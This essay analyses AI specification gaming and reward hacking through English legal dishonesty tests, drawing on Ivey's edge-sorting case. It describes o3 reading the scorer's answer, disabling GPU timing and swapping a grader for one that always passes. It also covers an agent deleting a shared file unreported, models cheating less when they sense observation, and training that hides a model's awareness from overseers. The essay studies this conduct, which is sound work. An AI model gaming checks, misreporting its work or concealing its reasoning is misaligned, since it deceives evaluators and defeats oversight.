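# When exploiting a loophole counts as dishonest: using legal dishonesty tests to judge specification gaming

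## Loopholes, specification gaming and the legal idea of dishonesty

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving what its designer intended. AI systems do it by exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, and they can often do so without saying anything false. People did much the same to casinos and employers long before, and courts have had to decide when such conduct is dishonest. English judges have disagreed about the test, mainly over whether a person's own view of their conduct should matter. They developed their tests for people, so any conclusion drawn from them about an AI model is an argument by analogy, not something a court has held.

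### A card table and a scoring program

Over two days in August 2012, the professional gambler Phil Ivey won about £7.7 million playing Punto Banco, a form of baccarat, at Crockfords, a London casino. A croupier deals cards face down to two positions, "player" and "banker", and gamblers bet on which will finish nearer to nine. Nobody makes any choices with the cards, so the game is pure chance, and the payout odds give the casino a small advantage. At Crockfords this house edge was 1.24% on player and 1.06% on banker, according to Lord Hughes's Supreme Court judgment that ended Ivey's dispute with the casino, *Ivey v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords* (2017).

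Ivey and another gambler, Cheung Yin Sun, beat that edge with a technique called edge-sorting, which relies on a manufacturing fault. The machine that cut some of Crockfords' cards left slightly more of the back pattern showing along one long edge than the other, a difference of less than a millimetre. A sharp-eyed player near the shoe (the box that holds the cards for dealing) can see which edge the next card is showing. Every card has the same fault, so this helps the player only once the cards are sorted. If all the 7s, 8s and 9s, the most valuable cards, sit one way round and the others sit the opposite way, the player gains a large advantage. The croupier has to turn the cards, because Crockfords would not reuse cards that a gambler had touched.

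Shortly before nine in the evening, Ivey asked for new cards and got a set with the fault. He asked whether he could have the same cards again if he won, and the senior croupier agreed, because Ivey wasn't bending them. He also got the croupier to cut only seven cards out of play, instead of about a whole pack as before, so that more cards would pass through her hands. At the end of each hand, as the croupier turned the cards face up, Sun called each one "good" or "not good" in Cantonese and had her turn the two kinds in different directions, supposedly to change the luck. Casinos are happy to indulge superstition in people who bet heavily, and the croupier did this for about 80 hands without knowing its real purpose. When the shoe ran out, Ivey asked to keep the cards, saying he had won £40,000 with them, though the casino could never work out whether he had. A machine then shuffled them,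 which kept each card facing the same direction, whereas a person shuffling by hand might have turned some of them round again. From then on Ivey could tell, before betting, whether the first card to the player position was a 7, 8 or 9.

With perfect play, that knowledge turns a house edge of just over 1% into a player's edge of about 6.5%. On a bet of £149,000, the stake Ivey had reached by the early morning, an expected loss of between £1,600 and £1,850 a hand becomes an expected gain of about £9,700. His betting record shows that the method worked. Three of the thirteen ranks are 7s, 8s and 9s, so the first card would be one of them on about 23% of blind bets on player. In the five shoes Ivey completed that night after the sorting, it was one of them on 105 of his 127 player bets, or 83%.

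Crockfords worked out from its camera footage what had happened, returned Ivey's £1 million deposit and refused to pay his winnings. Ivey sued. At the trial he freely described everything he had done and maintained that it was legitimate gamesmanship. The judge, Mr Justice Mitting, believed that Ivey sincerely thought so, but ruled against him because he held that it was cheating whatever Ivey called it. Two higher courts agreed. Lady Hale (2018), one of the judges who heard the final appeal, pointed out in her lecture *Dishonesty* that nobody has ever prosecuted Ivey for it.

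The AI case comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. In 2025 it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast version of a small routine that runs on a graphics chip. A scoring program timed the routine and compared its output with a known correct answer. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports that o3's routine did no calculation during scoring. It searched back through the running program, found the answer that the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the graphics chip to finish, so the routine appeared to run almost infinitely fast. In a note in the code, o3 openly described the shortcut and said the routine would do the real work when it wasn't being scored.

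Every card Ivey bet on had its ordinary value, and every number o3 returned was right. But both interfered with the process that gave those results their meaning, which was chance in the casino and measured speed in the test. o3 was more open about its method, which any reader of its code would find, whereas Ivey needed the croupier not to understand his. A judge also has less reliable evidence about o3. Mitting could watch Ivey give evidence and decide that he was sincere. METR could question o3 too, and o3 answered that its plan went against the user's intention, but it is much less clear how far to trust a model's account of itself.

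### Exploits, bugs, clever solutions and lies

The definition of specification gaming comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), in which DeepMind researchers collected around 60 examples. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a simulated boat earned points for hitting green blocks along a race course, and it circled, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the race.

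When the target is a score, many researchers call specification gaming "reward hacking", and they also loosely call it "cheating". NIST, the US standards agency, ties "reward hacking" to training, where a model can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. METR admits that its own use is looser, since o3 received no reward for its test scores; the behaviour in the test is evidence of a habit that training had rewarded. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. All of these uses describe specification gaming aimed at a score.

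The evaluator is the program, person or other model that does the scoring. People can be fooled just as programs can. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person watching thought it had grasped the object. An exploit is a single use of a flaw in the evaluator to gain credit.

An exploit is therefore different from a bug, which is the flaw itself and exists whether or not anyone uses it. Getting the croupier to sort the cards exploited a bug, the uneven card backs. A system can also benefit from a bug by accident, when its faulty work gets past a weak check. The result is an unearned pass, meaning credit for work that doesn't meet the task's intended requirements. An unearned pass alone doesn't show what the system was trying to do.

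Telling an exploit from a clever solution is harder. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that astonished human experts and helped to win the game. Nobody thinks that was gaming, because the designers wanted AlphaGo to win at Go. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum, and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. METR found in practice that it can take real knowledge of the field to tell a brilliant optimisation from a brittle hack. If o3 had found a faster method of calculation that no human had thought of, its score might have looked just as suspicious at first, but METR would have had good reason to welcome it. A judge therefore needs to know the purpose of the task, which the written instructions may not make clear.

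Lying is easier to distinguish from exploiting a loophole, because a liar asserts something they believe to be false, while an exploit can exist without any spoken or written falsehood. o3's routine, for example, returned a correct answer without any accompanying statement. Handing in work may still amount to an unspoken claim that the work solves the task, and whether it does matters a good deal.

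### What the law means by a state of mind

Many legal wrongs require both an act and a mental element, which is what the person knew, believed or intended. Forgery in English law requires an intention that somebody should accept the false document as genuine and act on it to their detriment. Theft requires dishonesty. A man who leaves a restaurant in a stranger's coat, thinking it is his own, does what a thief would do but commits no theft because he is not dishonest.

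METR had a similar problem with one of its software tasks, which allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR left the task out of its reward-hacking results because it couldn't tell from the models' behaviour whether they had learned to break the rule for the sake of the score or had forgotten it.

Whoever decides which it was is called the fact-finder. In an English criminal trial this is a jury or a bench of magistrates; in Ivey's civil case it was Mitting, sitting alone. The fact-finder works out what happened and what the person knew. A criminal jury must be sure, while a civil judge need only think something more likely than not. When dishonesty is at issue, the fact-finder also makes a value judgement about whether conduct of that kind, done with that knowledge, was dishonest.

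Parliament deliberately gave fact-finders almost no help with that last part. The word "dishonestly" became central to English criminal law through the Theft Act 1968, which largely used it in place of "fraudulently". Hale recounts that the committee that designed the Act preferred it because laymen can easily recognise dishonesty, whereas "fraud" might seem to need a lawyer to explain it. The Act contains a few specific rules, such as one for people who believe they have a legal right to the property (the man with the coat), but otherwise leaves the word undefined. In 1973 the Court of Appeal held in *R v Feely* that judges must not define it for juries either. When the word was "fraudulently", the judge had ruled on whether a given state of mind qualified.

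Hughes compares dishonesty to an elephant, which people recognise when they see it but would struggle to define. He accepts that people will argue about borderline cases, but thinks juries have generally coped well, in cases as different as sophisticated banking practices and the removal of golf balls at night from a lake on a private course.

That is a judge's view of half a century of trials of people. An obvious advantage of applying the same approach to AI is that the standard can cover exploits nobody foresaw. The drafters in 1968 were not thinking about edge-sorting, let alone a doctored clock on a graphics chip. But the approach relies entirely on the fact-finder recognising dishonesty when they see it. Most jurors can picture a man wading into a lake for golf balls, but it is much less clear that they can picture a program reading its scorer's answer, or that they would agree on whether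 it was dishonest if they could.

### How common this is now

How often agents cheat varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the worst rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

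I would not draw conclusions from the small differences, because Opus 5.5's uncertainty range runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

 

Besides tricks played on a scorer, Gray Swan's category includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. That is bad conduct, but it is quite different from o3 doctoring the clock, and a court might well describe it differently.

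Cheating rates for the same models differ on other tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Fable 5.2 about 10% on a benchmark that peralice helped to run. In one of the benchmark's environments, which offered a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by describing the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The author calls these results tentative. If they hold up, a model's cheating rate may be low partly because the model detects signs that it is being observed.

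Opportunity and instructions also matter. In METR's 2025 tests, o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring function. METR knew of only one human doing anything similar on its tasks, although the humans had a financial incentive to score well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests is accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. An agent could take that instruction as permission, which is relevant to whether its cheating was dishonest.

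Most of these counts depend on how researchers define the behaviour and how well they can detect it. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed evidence on whether more capable models reward hack more often, but good evidence that they do it in more sophisticated ways. All of these rates count behaviour, so they don't establish the mental element needed for dishonesty.

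### The order of the judge's work

Anyone judging whether an exploit is dishonest should first choose a test, because the test determines which facts to look for. Under an own-standards test, conduct is dishonest only if the agent itself regards it as dishonest. Under the Ghosh test, which English criminal courts used from 1982 to 2017, conduct is dishonest if ordinary honest people would call it dishonest and the agent realised that they would. The Ivey test, which replaced it, judges the conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people, given what the agent knew or believed about the facts.

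The next step is to establish what the system did and what it knew. Code and logs will often show what it did, but they may not show what it knew. The judge then applies the standard to these facts. Both the Ghosh and Ivey tests use a community standard, the honesty of ordinary decent people as a jury, judge or panel applies it.

Action comes last, though some actions can be taken before deciding whether the conduct was dishonest. Crockfords returned Ivey's deposit and kept the winnings long before any court had ruled. METR removes the successful reward hacks it finds from the capability scores it reports, and it can do so without calling o3 dishonest.

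## Choosing a test: the agent's own standards, the Ghosh test or the Ivey test

English courts now use a single test for dishonesty in civil and criminal cases. It doesn't bind people judging an AI system, so they have to decide which test to use and why. English judges argued for nearly fifty years about how much the agent's own moral outlook should count. Some of their arguments apply well to software, while others depend on the possibility that the defendant may go to prison.

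### Bookmakers and the agent's own standards

Gilks placed bets with a bookmaker and won £10.62. The bookmaker wrongly thought Gilks had backed another winning horse and paid him £117.25. Gilks noticed the mistake and kept the money. According to Spearman's *Ivey v Genting and Dishonesty*, his defence to a charge of theft was that keeping an overpayment from a bookmaker is not dishonest, though he accepted that it would be wrong to keep too much change from a grocer.

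The judge told the jurors to put themselves in Gilks's position and decide whether he thought he was acting honestly or dishonestly. This is the own-standards test. The jury still convicted him, presumably because they didn't believe him, and in 1972 the Court of Appeal approved the judge's instruction.

The best argument for the test is that the word "dishonesty" seems to describe a person's state of mind. Someone who sincerely sees nothing wrong in what they are doing doesn't have the guilty conscience that we expect of a cheat. In *R v Landy*, a bank fraud case of 1981, the Court of Appeal warned jurors not to reason that because they would have known they were acting dishonestly, the defendant must have known it too. Defendants who claim to have acted honestly can still be convicted, because the claim is only evidence and a jury can reject it. The test also spares the jury from working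 out what ordinary people think.

When the agent is an AI model, its own view matters for a different reason. If a model takes a shortcut that it would itself describe as dishonest, then whatever it has learned about honesty isn't controlling what it does, and its overseer should want to know that.

But this test acquits anyone who the jury believes sincerely thought they were acting honestly. The judge in *R v Greenstein* (1975) made this point with some exaggeration when he said that everybody accused of dishonesty would go free if the jury applied the accused's own standards. Gilks was convicted, and many thieves know they are being dishonest. Gilks's case is also a weak precedent. Hughes points out that Gilks appealed because he thought the judge's direction was too hard on him, so the Court of Appeal had no reason to consider whether it was too generous.

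An AI model may not have settled standards of its own. Its answers may describe the same trick as resourceful in one conversation and dishonest in the next, depending on the wording of the question. The verdict under an own-standards test would then depend on which answer the judge happened to get.

### Robin Hood, the free bus and the Ghosh test

Ghosh was a surgeon filling in for a hospital consultant. The prosecution accused him of claiming money for operations that another surgeon had performed or that the National Health Service was already paying for. In *R v Ghosh* (1982), the Court of Appeal held that he would have lost under any test of dishonesty, but it used his case to sort out conflicting earlier decisions.

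Under the Ghosh test, the jury first decides whether what the defendant did was dishonest by the ordinary standards of reasonable and honest people. If it wasn't, they acquit. If it was, they convict only if the defendant must have realised that it was dishonest by those standards (the awareness requirement).

The judges reached the Ghosh test by asking whether "dishonestly" in the *Theft Act 1968* describes a course of conduct or a state of mind. They imagined a visitor from a country where public transport is free, who takes an English bus on his first day and gets off without paying. They thought his conduct, viewed alone, was dishonest, but his mind was clearly honest and Parliament could not have meant to catch him. They also relied on section 2(1) of the Act, which lists three beliefs that stop a taking from being dishonest, including a belief that the owner would have consented. All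 three depend on what the defendant actually believed, and the judges found it hard to see how they could fit with a purely objective test.

Robin Hood, the judges' other famous example, thinks it is right to rob the rich. He isn't dishonest under an own-standards test, but he is under the Ghosh test, because he knows that ordinary people would call the robbery dishonest, even if he disagrees with them. The judges took the same view of campaigners who remove animals from vivisection laboratories. The awareness requirement protects only people who don't realise that ordinary people would call their actions dishonest.

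This is an attractive compromise. People can't set the standards they are judged by, but they are dishonest only if they know they are breaking everyone else's. The test also allows that someone who openly defies a rule may not be dishonest. In *Boggeln v Williams* (1978), a man whose electricity had been cut off for late payment reconnected it himself, told the electricity board what he was doing, and believed that he would be able to pay. The Court of Appeal thought a jury might well find such a man "disobedient or impudent, but not dishonest". An AI agent that tells its user plainly about a shortcut could be in much the same position.

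### How the civil courts' test became the Ivey test

While criminal juries were applying *Ghosh*, judges in civil cases were developing a different rule. It began in cases about people who help a trustee to misuse trust money, and who are liable only if they acted dishonestly. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), Lord Nicholls gave the judgment of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries. He held that acting dishonestly means not acting as an honest person would in the circumstances. Those circumstances are what the defendant actually knew, not what a reasonable person would have noticed. Honesty "is not an optional scale", he said, so the same standard applies to everyone.

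Civil judges wavered in *Twinsectra v Yardley* (2002), where most of the House of Lords wanted an awareness requirement like the one in *Ghosh*. Lord Hoffmann wrote there that a dishonest person must be conscious of transgressing ordinary standards. Three years later, in the Privy Council case *Barlow Clowes v Eurotrust*, he explained that he had meant the defendant must be conscious of the features of the transaction that make it transgress those standards, but need not have thought about what the standards are. The Ivey test differs from the Ghosh test in not requiring the defendant to be aware of transgressing ordinary standards.

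Hughes adopted the civil rule for all purposes in 2017. Under the Ivey test, the fact-finder first works out what the person actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although it's harder to accept that someone held an unreasonable one. The fact-finder then decides whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. The person doesn't have to realise that those people would call it dishonest.

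The Supreme Court didn't need any of this to decide Ivey's claim, because he had already lost on the ground that he cheated. Lower courts therefore weren't sure whether to follow Hughes's test in criminal trials. The Court of Appeal settled the question in *Booth & Anor v R* (2020), usually known as *Barton*. David Barton ran a luxury nursing home and took about £4.1 million from wealthy, mostly childless residents, two of whom paid him £500,000 each for Rolls-Royces worth a fraction of that. The Court of Appeal treated Hughes's test as binding in every criminal case and said it did so without reluctance.

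Although this test is usually called objective, the jury still considers what the defendant believed. Hughes argues that the judges in *Ghosh* missed this when they discussed the man on the bus. The man believes that the bus is free, and ordinary people see nothing dishonest in not paying for a free bus, so the jury acquits him without an awareness requirement. Hughes says the same of a child who doesn't know the rules, and of someone who misreads a bus pass and travels before it becomes valid at ten in the morning. He compares the method with self-defence, where jurors take the facts as the defendant believed them to be and then judge whether the response was reasonable.

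*Greenstein* is a good illustration because the defendants were exploiting a loophole. Investors who applied for newly issued shares often received only some of what they asked for. The defendants applied under several names for far more shares than they could afford and sent cheques for the full amount, hoping that refunds would reach their accounts in time to cover the cheques. The practice was discouraged but legal. The judge told the jurors to consider whether these men actually believed the cheques would be met. The jurors were to use their own standards to decide whether the men had been dishonest.

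In *Barton*, the Court of Appeal read "facts" broadly to include all the circumstances known to the accused, everything that led them to act as they did and, where relevant, their experience and intelligence. A coding agent might similarly find a file of expected answers in its working folder and believe that the user had supplied it as reference data. Reading the answers would then be no more dishonest than the visitor's free ride. If the agent knew that the file belonged to the scorer, a judge would have to assess the same act quite differently.

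### The three tests as conditions

Let O mean that the agent thinks its conduct is dishonest. Let S mean that the community would think it dishonest, given the facts as the agent believed them. Let K mean that the agent realises that S is true. The own-standards test requires O, the Ghosh test requires both S and K, and the Ivey test requires only S.

Three yes-or-no conditions normally allow eight combinations. Nobody can realise something that isn't true, so K never holds without S, which rules out two of the eight. The other six are as follows.

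| O | S | K | Own standards | Ghosh | Ivey | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | A fraudster with no illusions |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not dishonest | Dishonest | Dishonest | Robin Hood |
| Yes | Yes | No | Dishonest | Not dishonest | Dishonest | Someone who feels guilty but wrongly supposes that nobody else would mind |
| No | Yes | No | Not dishonest | Not dishonest | Dishonest | Gilks, if he thought everyone agreed with him about bookmakers |
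| Yes | No | No | Dishonest | Not dishonest | Not dishonest | Someone with unusually strict scruples |
| No | No | No | Not dishonest | Not dishonest | Not dishonest | The visitor on the bus |

The Ghosh test requires both S and K, while the Ivey test requires only S, so every Ghosh finding is also an Ivey finding. The two tests differ in the two rows where the community would condemn the conduct but the agent doesn't realise it, which is dishonest only under Ivey. The own-standards test shares some findings with each of the others, but Robin Hood is dishonest under both of them and not under his own standards, while the over-scrupulous person is dishonest only under the own-standards test.

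Conduct that passes the Ivey test also passes the Ghosh test, so a judge doesn't need to investigate K until they have established S. This helps when judging AI models, because what a model realised about other people's standards is likely to be much harder to prove than what it did.

The result depends on S meaning the same thing in both tests. Here S follows Hughes and includes the agent's beliefs about the facts. The judges in *Ghosh* seem to have used a cruder version, since they called the bus passenger's conduct dishonest and relied on the awareness requirement to clear him. On their version, a person with secret permission to take a painting might conceivably fail the Ghosh test, because she knows what onlookers would think, but pass the Ivey test. No sensible jury would convict her, but the possibility is a good reason to define S carefully before comparing the tests.

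In practice, the differences between the *Ghosh* and *Ivey* tests have hardly mattered for people. Ghosh himself would have lost under either test. Baker (2024), in *What Is Dishonestly For?*, and Wang (2022), in *Mistaking theft*, disagree about almost everything else but agree that Barton would also have lost under either. *Abandoning Dishonesty*, by Bohlander, reports that when the former Law Commissioner David Ormerod informally polled about 150 practitioners at a conference in 2017, only one had ever been in a case where the judge gave the jury the Ghosh direction. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, attacked the Ghosh test in 1999. But according to *Righting another wrong turn*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers 6KBW, it had decided by 2002 that the test was unproblematic in practice.

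This is probably because adults who grow up in a society mostly know what other people in it call dishonest, so S and K rarely differ. We have much less reason to assume this for an AI model. Its training data may include more writing about honesty than any juror has read, but its developer has also trained it on scored tasks, which could make S and K differ.

### Warped standards and trained models

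Hughes's main objection to *Ghosh* is that it favours defendants with bad values, because the further a defendant's standards are from everyone else's, the less likely a jury is to convict him. Hughes thinks *Gilks* proves this danger, since someone who is truthful about his odd opinion of bookmakers would have to be acquitted.

This criticism of the own-standards test is surely right, but it goes too far when applied to *Ghosh*. Under the Ghosh test, Gilks would avoid a finding of dishonesty only if he also thought that ordinary people shared his opinion of bookmakers. If he knew that his opinion was eccentric, he would be dishonest, like Robin Hood. Baker stresses this difference between disagreeing with a standard and being mistaken about it, and complains that Hughes treated the awareness requirement as if it let each defendant set the standard.

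Hughes answers that people are very good at talking themselves into things. The campaigner who takes laboratory animals may be so sure of her cause that she persuades herself that nobody could call the taking dishonest. If so, strong enough convictions can remove the awareness that *Ghosh* requires. Baker responds that juries can tell whether a belief is sincere, because the more unreasonable it is, the less likely they are to accept that anyone held it. The evidence from practice favours Baker, since nobody has identified a series of dishonest defendants who were acquitted because of *Ghosh*.

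The objection is much stronger when somebody else can choose the agent's standards. Suppose a developer trains a coding model on tasks with weak scoring programs, and the model repeatedly earns rewards by writing code that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The training might lead the model to see nothing dishonest in the practice, which makes O false. It might lead the model to think that ordinary people wouldn't object either, which makes K false. Or it might lead the model to believe that the people who set such tasks are happy with any output that passes. That could make S false, because the community judges the model on the facts as the model believed them to be.

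If training rewards a model for exploiting loopholes, the model may stop considering this dishonest. That change would clear it under an own-standards test but would make no difference under the Ghosh test. The Ghosh test would clear the model if it came to believe that ordinary honest people don't consider the conduct dishonest. Neither change helps under the Ivey test, so the rewards that produced the habit can't also excuse it by changing the model's values. Only a change in what the model believes about the facts could excuse it.

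A developer who wanted a clean record could do this on purpose. It could train the model on conversations in which people approve of gaming a scorer or, more crudely, penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions that someone might call the exploit dishonest. The penalty might only stop the model from writing the thought down, but an outside judge who has to prove K would still lose the evidence. The number of Ghosh findings could fall to zero while the model exploited loopholes just as often. The judges in *Ghosh* had no need to guard against this, because no human defendant has an employer who can edit his sense of what other people think.

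A developer could also manipulate the Ivey test by teaching a model false facts, for example by training it to assume that the owner of every scoring program permits any route to a high score. But a false belief of that kind is easier to expose. The owner can state in the task that hard-coded answers are not allowed, and a model that has read and understood this can't go on believing the opposite about that task. Showing a model that it is wrong about the public's moral opinions would take much more than one sentence. The Ivey test is therefore harder to game, which is a strong reason to prefer it when overseeing systems that have learned to game tests.

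### Whether blame needs awareness

The case against the Ivey test is that it unfairly condemns people for breaking a standard they didn't know about. Baker argues that you can't intend to act dishonestly unless you know or believe that what you're doing is dishonest. The usual reply is that ignorance of the law is no excuse. Baker answers that this principle assumes people could have found out what the law was. They can look up the offence of theft in advance, but not what a particular jury will decide about a particular deal. Under *Barton*, a defendant who gets that wrong is guilty even if the mistake was reasonable, which Baker describes as strict liability about honesty. Baker contrasts this with the Bribery Act 2010, under which a briber is guilty only if they intend the person they bribe to act improperly, so a sincere mistake about what counts as proper is a defence.

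Bohlander makes the related complaint that criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind for each part of the wrongful act, and that *Ivey* drops this requirement for dishonesty. It isn't even clear whether the jury must think the defendant ought to have known better. Bohlander also quotes Karl Laird's criticism that Hughes tested the rule on the easy case of the bus, when he should have considered complex financial transactions far outside a juror's experience. Those are the cases where an honest person is most likely to misjudge what others will think. In *Barton*, the Court of Appeal referred to an article by Ormerod and Laird that lists issues arising from *Ivey*, and left those issues for later cases.

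Wang thinks the danger to innocent people is small, because most of them have made a mistake about the facts or about who owns what, and those defences are still available under *Ivey*. Wang also argues that a standard which shifted with each defendant's opinion wouldn't be a standard. That is a good argument against the own-standards test but not against *Ghosh*, where the standard stays fixed and the jury asks only whether the defendant knew it. Wang suggests that a mistake about honesty might still excuse someone if any reasonable person would have made it, but Hughes's wording has no such exception.

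Unlike Hughes, the Australian Parliament wrote the awareness requirement into statute. Its *Criminal Code Amendment (Theft, Fraud, Bribery, and Related Offences) Bill 1999* defined "dishonest" as dishonest by the standards of ordinary people and known by the defendant to be so. Parliament passed the bill in 2000, nearly two decades after *Ghosh*, and the definition became section 130.3 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code. The section's wording may have changed since then.

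English judges also kept the awareness requirement for solicitors facing professional discipline until *Ivey*. In *Bryant v Law Society* (2007), which Spearman quotes at length, the court knew that the Privy Council had dropped this requirement in civil cases but declined to follow it. Because a finding of dishonesty normally ends a solicitor's career, the court thought such a finding should require a dishonest mind in the full sense, including awareness.

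On that reasoning, the fairness argument is much weaker when the only consequence is that a developer corrects a model. Barton went to prison for 21 years, but a model doesn't lose its liberty or livelihood when a developer changes its training because it exploited a scorer. The developer would want to make that change even if the model had made an innocent mistake, so there is no need to prove guilt first.

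The argument still has some force, because a verdict on a model also affects people. A developer could lose customers because a panel decided, after the event, that a clever trick was dishonest, and could then fairly raise Baker's point about notice. Whoever runs the assessment can address this by publishing worked examples of what they count as dishonest before anyone takes the test, a practical remedy that the criminal law mostly lacks.

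K also matters for a reason unrelated to fairness. A model that exploits a scorer without realising that anyone would object may only need to be told not to. If it realised and did it anyway, telling it again is unlikely to help, and there is more reason to worry about how it behaves on other tasks. The Ivey test alone would put both models in the same category. It is sensible to use the Ivey test for the verdict and record any evidence of awareness separately. Anyone who wants to go further and conclude that a model can't be trusted should ask for that evidence first.

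### When the agent thinks it has permission

The Ivey test depends on separating an agent's beliefs about facts, which count in its favour, from its beliefs about standards, which don't. This is hardest when the agent believes that the evaluator allows the exploit, because that could be a belief about what the people running the evaluation have agreed to or an opinion about what is fair.

Section 2(1)(b) of the *Theft Act 1968* deals with a similar problem. Taking someone's property isn't dishonest if the taker believes that the owner would consent "if the other knew of the appropriation and the circumstances of it". Wang classes a mistaken belief of this kind as a mistake of fact. The section covers only theft, and the Fraud Act 2006 has no equivalent, so applying it to AI takes it well beyond its legal scope. But it is a useful model because it requires a specific belief, that this owner,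 rather than people in general, would consent with full knowledge of how the taking happened.

For an exploit, the question is whether the agent believed that the person responsible for the evaluation would accept the result if they knew exactly how the agent got it. The relevant owner is that person, not the scoring program. A pass awarded by the program to a hard-coded answer isn't consent, just as leaving a till unlocked isn't consent to theft. An agent might sincerely mistake the pass for consent, and under *Ivey* a sincere mistake counts even if it is unreasonable. But the more unreasonable the mistake, the stronger the evidence has to be that the agent really made it.

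If an agent believes that the task's author doesn't mind hard-coded answers, that is a belief about a fact. It counts, and an ordinary person would probably see nothing dishonest in what the agent did. If the agent instead believes that the author would object, but that anyone who writes such a weak test deserves to have it exploited, the second belief is an opinion about standards and doesn't count. Gilks took a similar view of bookmakers. Ivey's belief that edge-sorting was legitimate was also an opinion about standards, since he can hardly have thought that the casino would have agreed to the plan if it had understood it.

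Wang's discussion of the bus suggests a way to tell the two apart. The visitor would have paid if she had known that there was a fare, and she wasn't claiming that it is honest to dodge a fare you know is due. So a judge can ask whether a short message from the author forbidding the shortcut would have stopped the agent. If so, the mistake was probably about permission; otherwise it wasn't. With a model, unlike a defendant in court, somebody can run this experiment by repeating the task with the prohibition added. A model that ignores the prohibition can hardly have been relying on permission. Obedience is weaker evidence, because a model that obeys may never have thought about permission the first time, in which case it lacked the actual belief that section 2(1) requires.

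Section 2(1)(a) is more awkward, because it protects a person who believes he has a legal right to the property, even if he knows the owner would object. An agent that games a specification could argue that the instructions said it would get credit for passing the tests, so once it passed them it was entitled to the credit, whatever the person who wrote them was hoping for. If the agent really took the instructions as the whole bargain, this looks like a belief about the terms of the task, and it should count. The agents in Vaid's experiment had much the same instructions and could easily have read them that way.

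However, the analogy is weaker here than it is for consent. Property law decides who owns a car, and a person can be right or wrong about that without knowing anyone's purposes, but no such body of law governs a test. A test's terms usually include an unwritten understanding that the score is meant to measure something, so an agent that knows what the score is for knows that the written instructions aren't the only terms. When METR questioned o3, it said that its plan went against the user's intention. If that was also its view while it was doing the work, it didn't believe the user consented, and it would struggle to claim that it thought it was entitled to the result.

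The cases that remain doubtful involve custom. An agent may believe that everyone who works on a certain kind of benchmark tunes their code to the known tests, and that nobody minds. That is a belief about facts, so under the broad reading in *Barton* the fact-finder should take it into account. Whether the custom is honest is a question of standards, and English judges can tell juries that no profession or market has its own standard of honesty, a direction that goes back to *R v Hayes*. A fact-finder can respect both points by accepting the agent's belief about the custom and then asking how ordinary people would judge someone who held it. They may well see nothing dishonest if the agent thought that the people relying on the score knew about the custom and allowed for it. They are likely to be less forgiving if the agent thought that the custom was common among competitors but unknown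 to those people.

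## Deciding whether an exploit with no false statement can be dishonest

The Ivey test doesn't require a lie, only conduct that ordinary decent people would call dishonest. Someone defending an AI model that gamed its scorer might still say that the model can't have been dishonest because it told no lies. Many people do think of honesty mainly as not saying false things, and some criminal offences depend on a false statement. When faced with this defence, courts have held that a person can be dishonest without deceiving anyone, have found a false statement in what a person did rather than said, and have sometimes accepted the defence and concluded that there was no fraud.

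### Film pirates who deceived nobody

A pickpocket is dishonest even if he says nothing to his victim. It is less obvious that someone can commit fraud without deceiving anyone, because the word "fraud" suggests deception. In *Scott v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1975), the defendants bribed cinema employees to take out reels of film overnight, copied the films, and distributed the copies for profit. Prosecutors charged them with conspiracy to defraud, and the defendants argued that they weren't guilty because their plan didn't involve deceiving anyone.

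The House of Lords rejected the argument. In *Ivey*, Hughes summarises its decision as holding that deception is a very common way of defrauding people but not the only one. It is also fraud to use dishonest means to deprive someone of something that is theirs, or that they would or might otherwise have been entitled to.

Without the words "dishonest means", this definition would cover a lot of normal business, because a company that wins a customer from a rival also deprives the rival of money it might have earned. Hughes says the dishonesty requirement separates the crime from normal business. The fact-finder therefore has to identify something wrong with how the defendant caused the loss. That was easy in *Scott*, because the pirates had paid employees to betray their employers.

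One exploit that METR found in 2025 has a similar structure. Asked to solve programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the function that marks the answers with one that always reports success, then submitted a trivial program. Anyone relying on the result lost an accurate measurement because o3 had interfered with the marking. A fact-finder could call that dishonest without first looking for a false statement.

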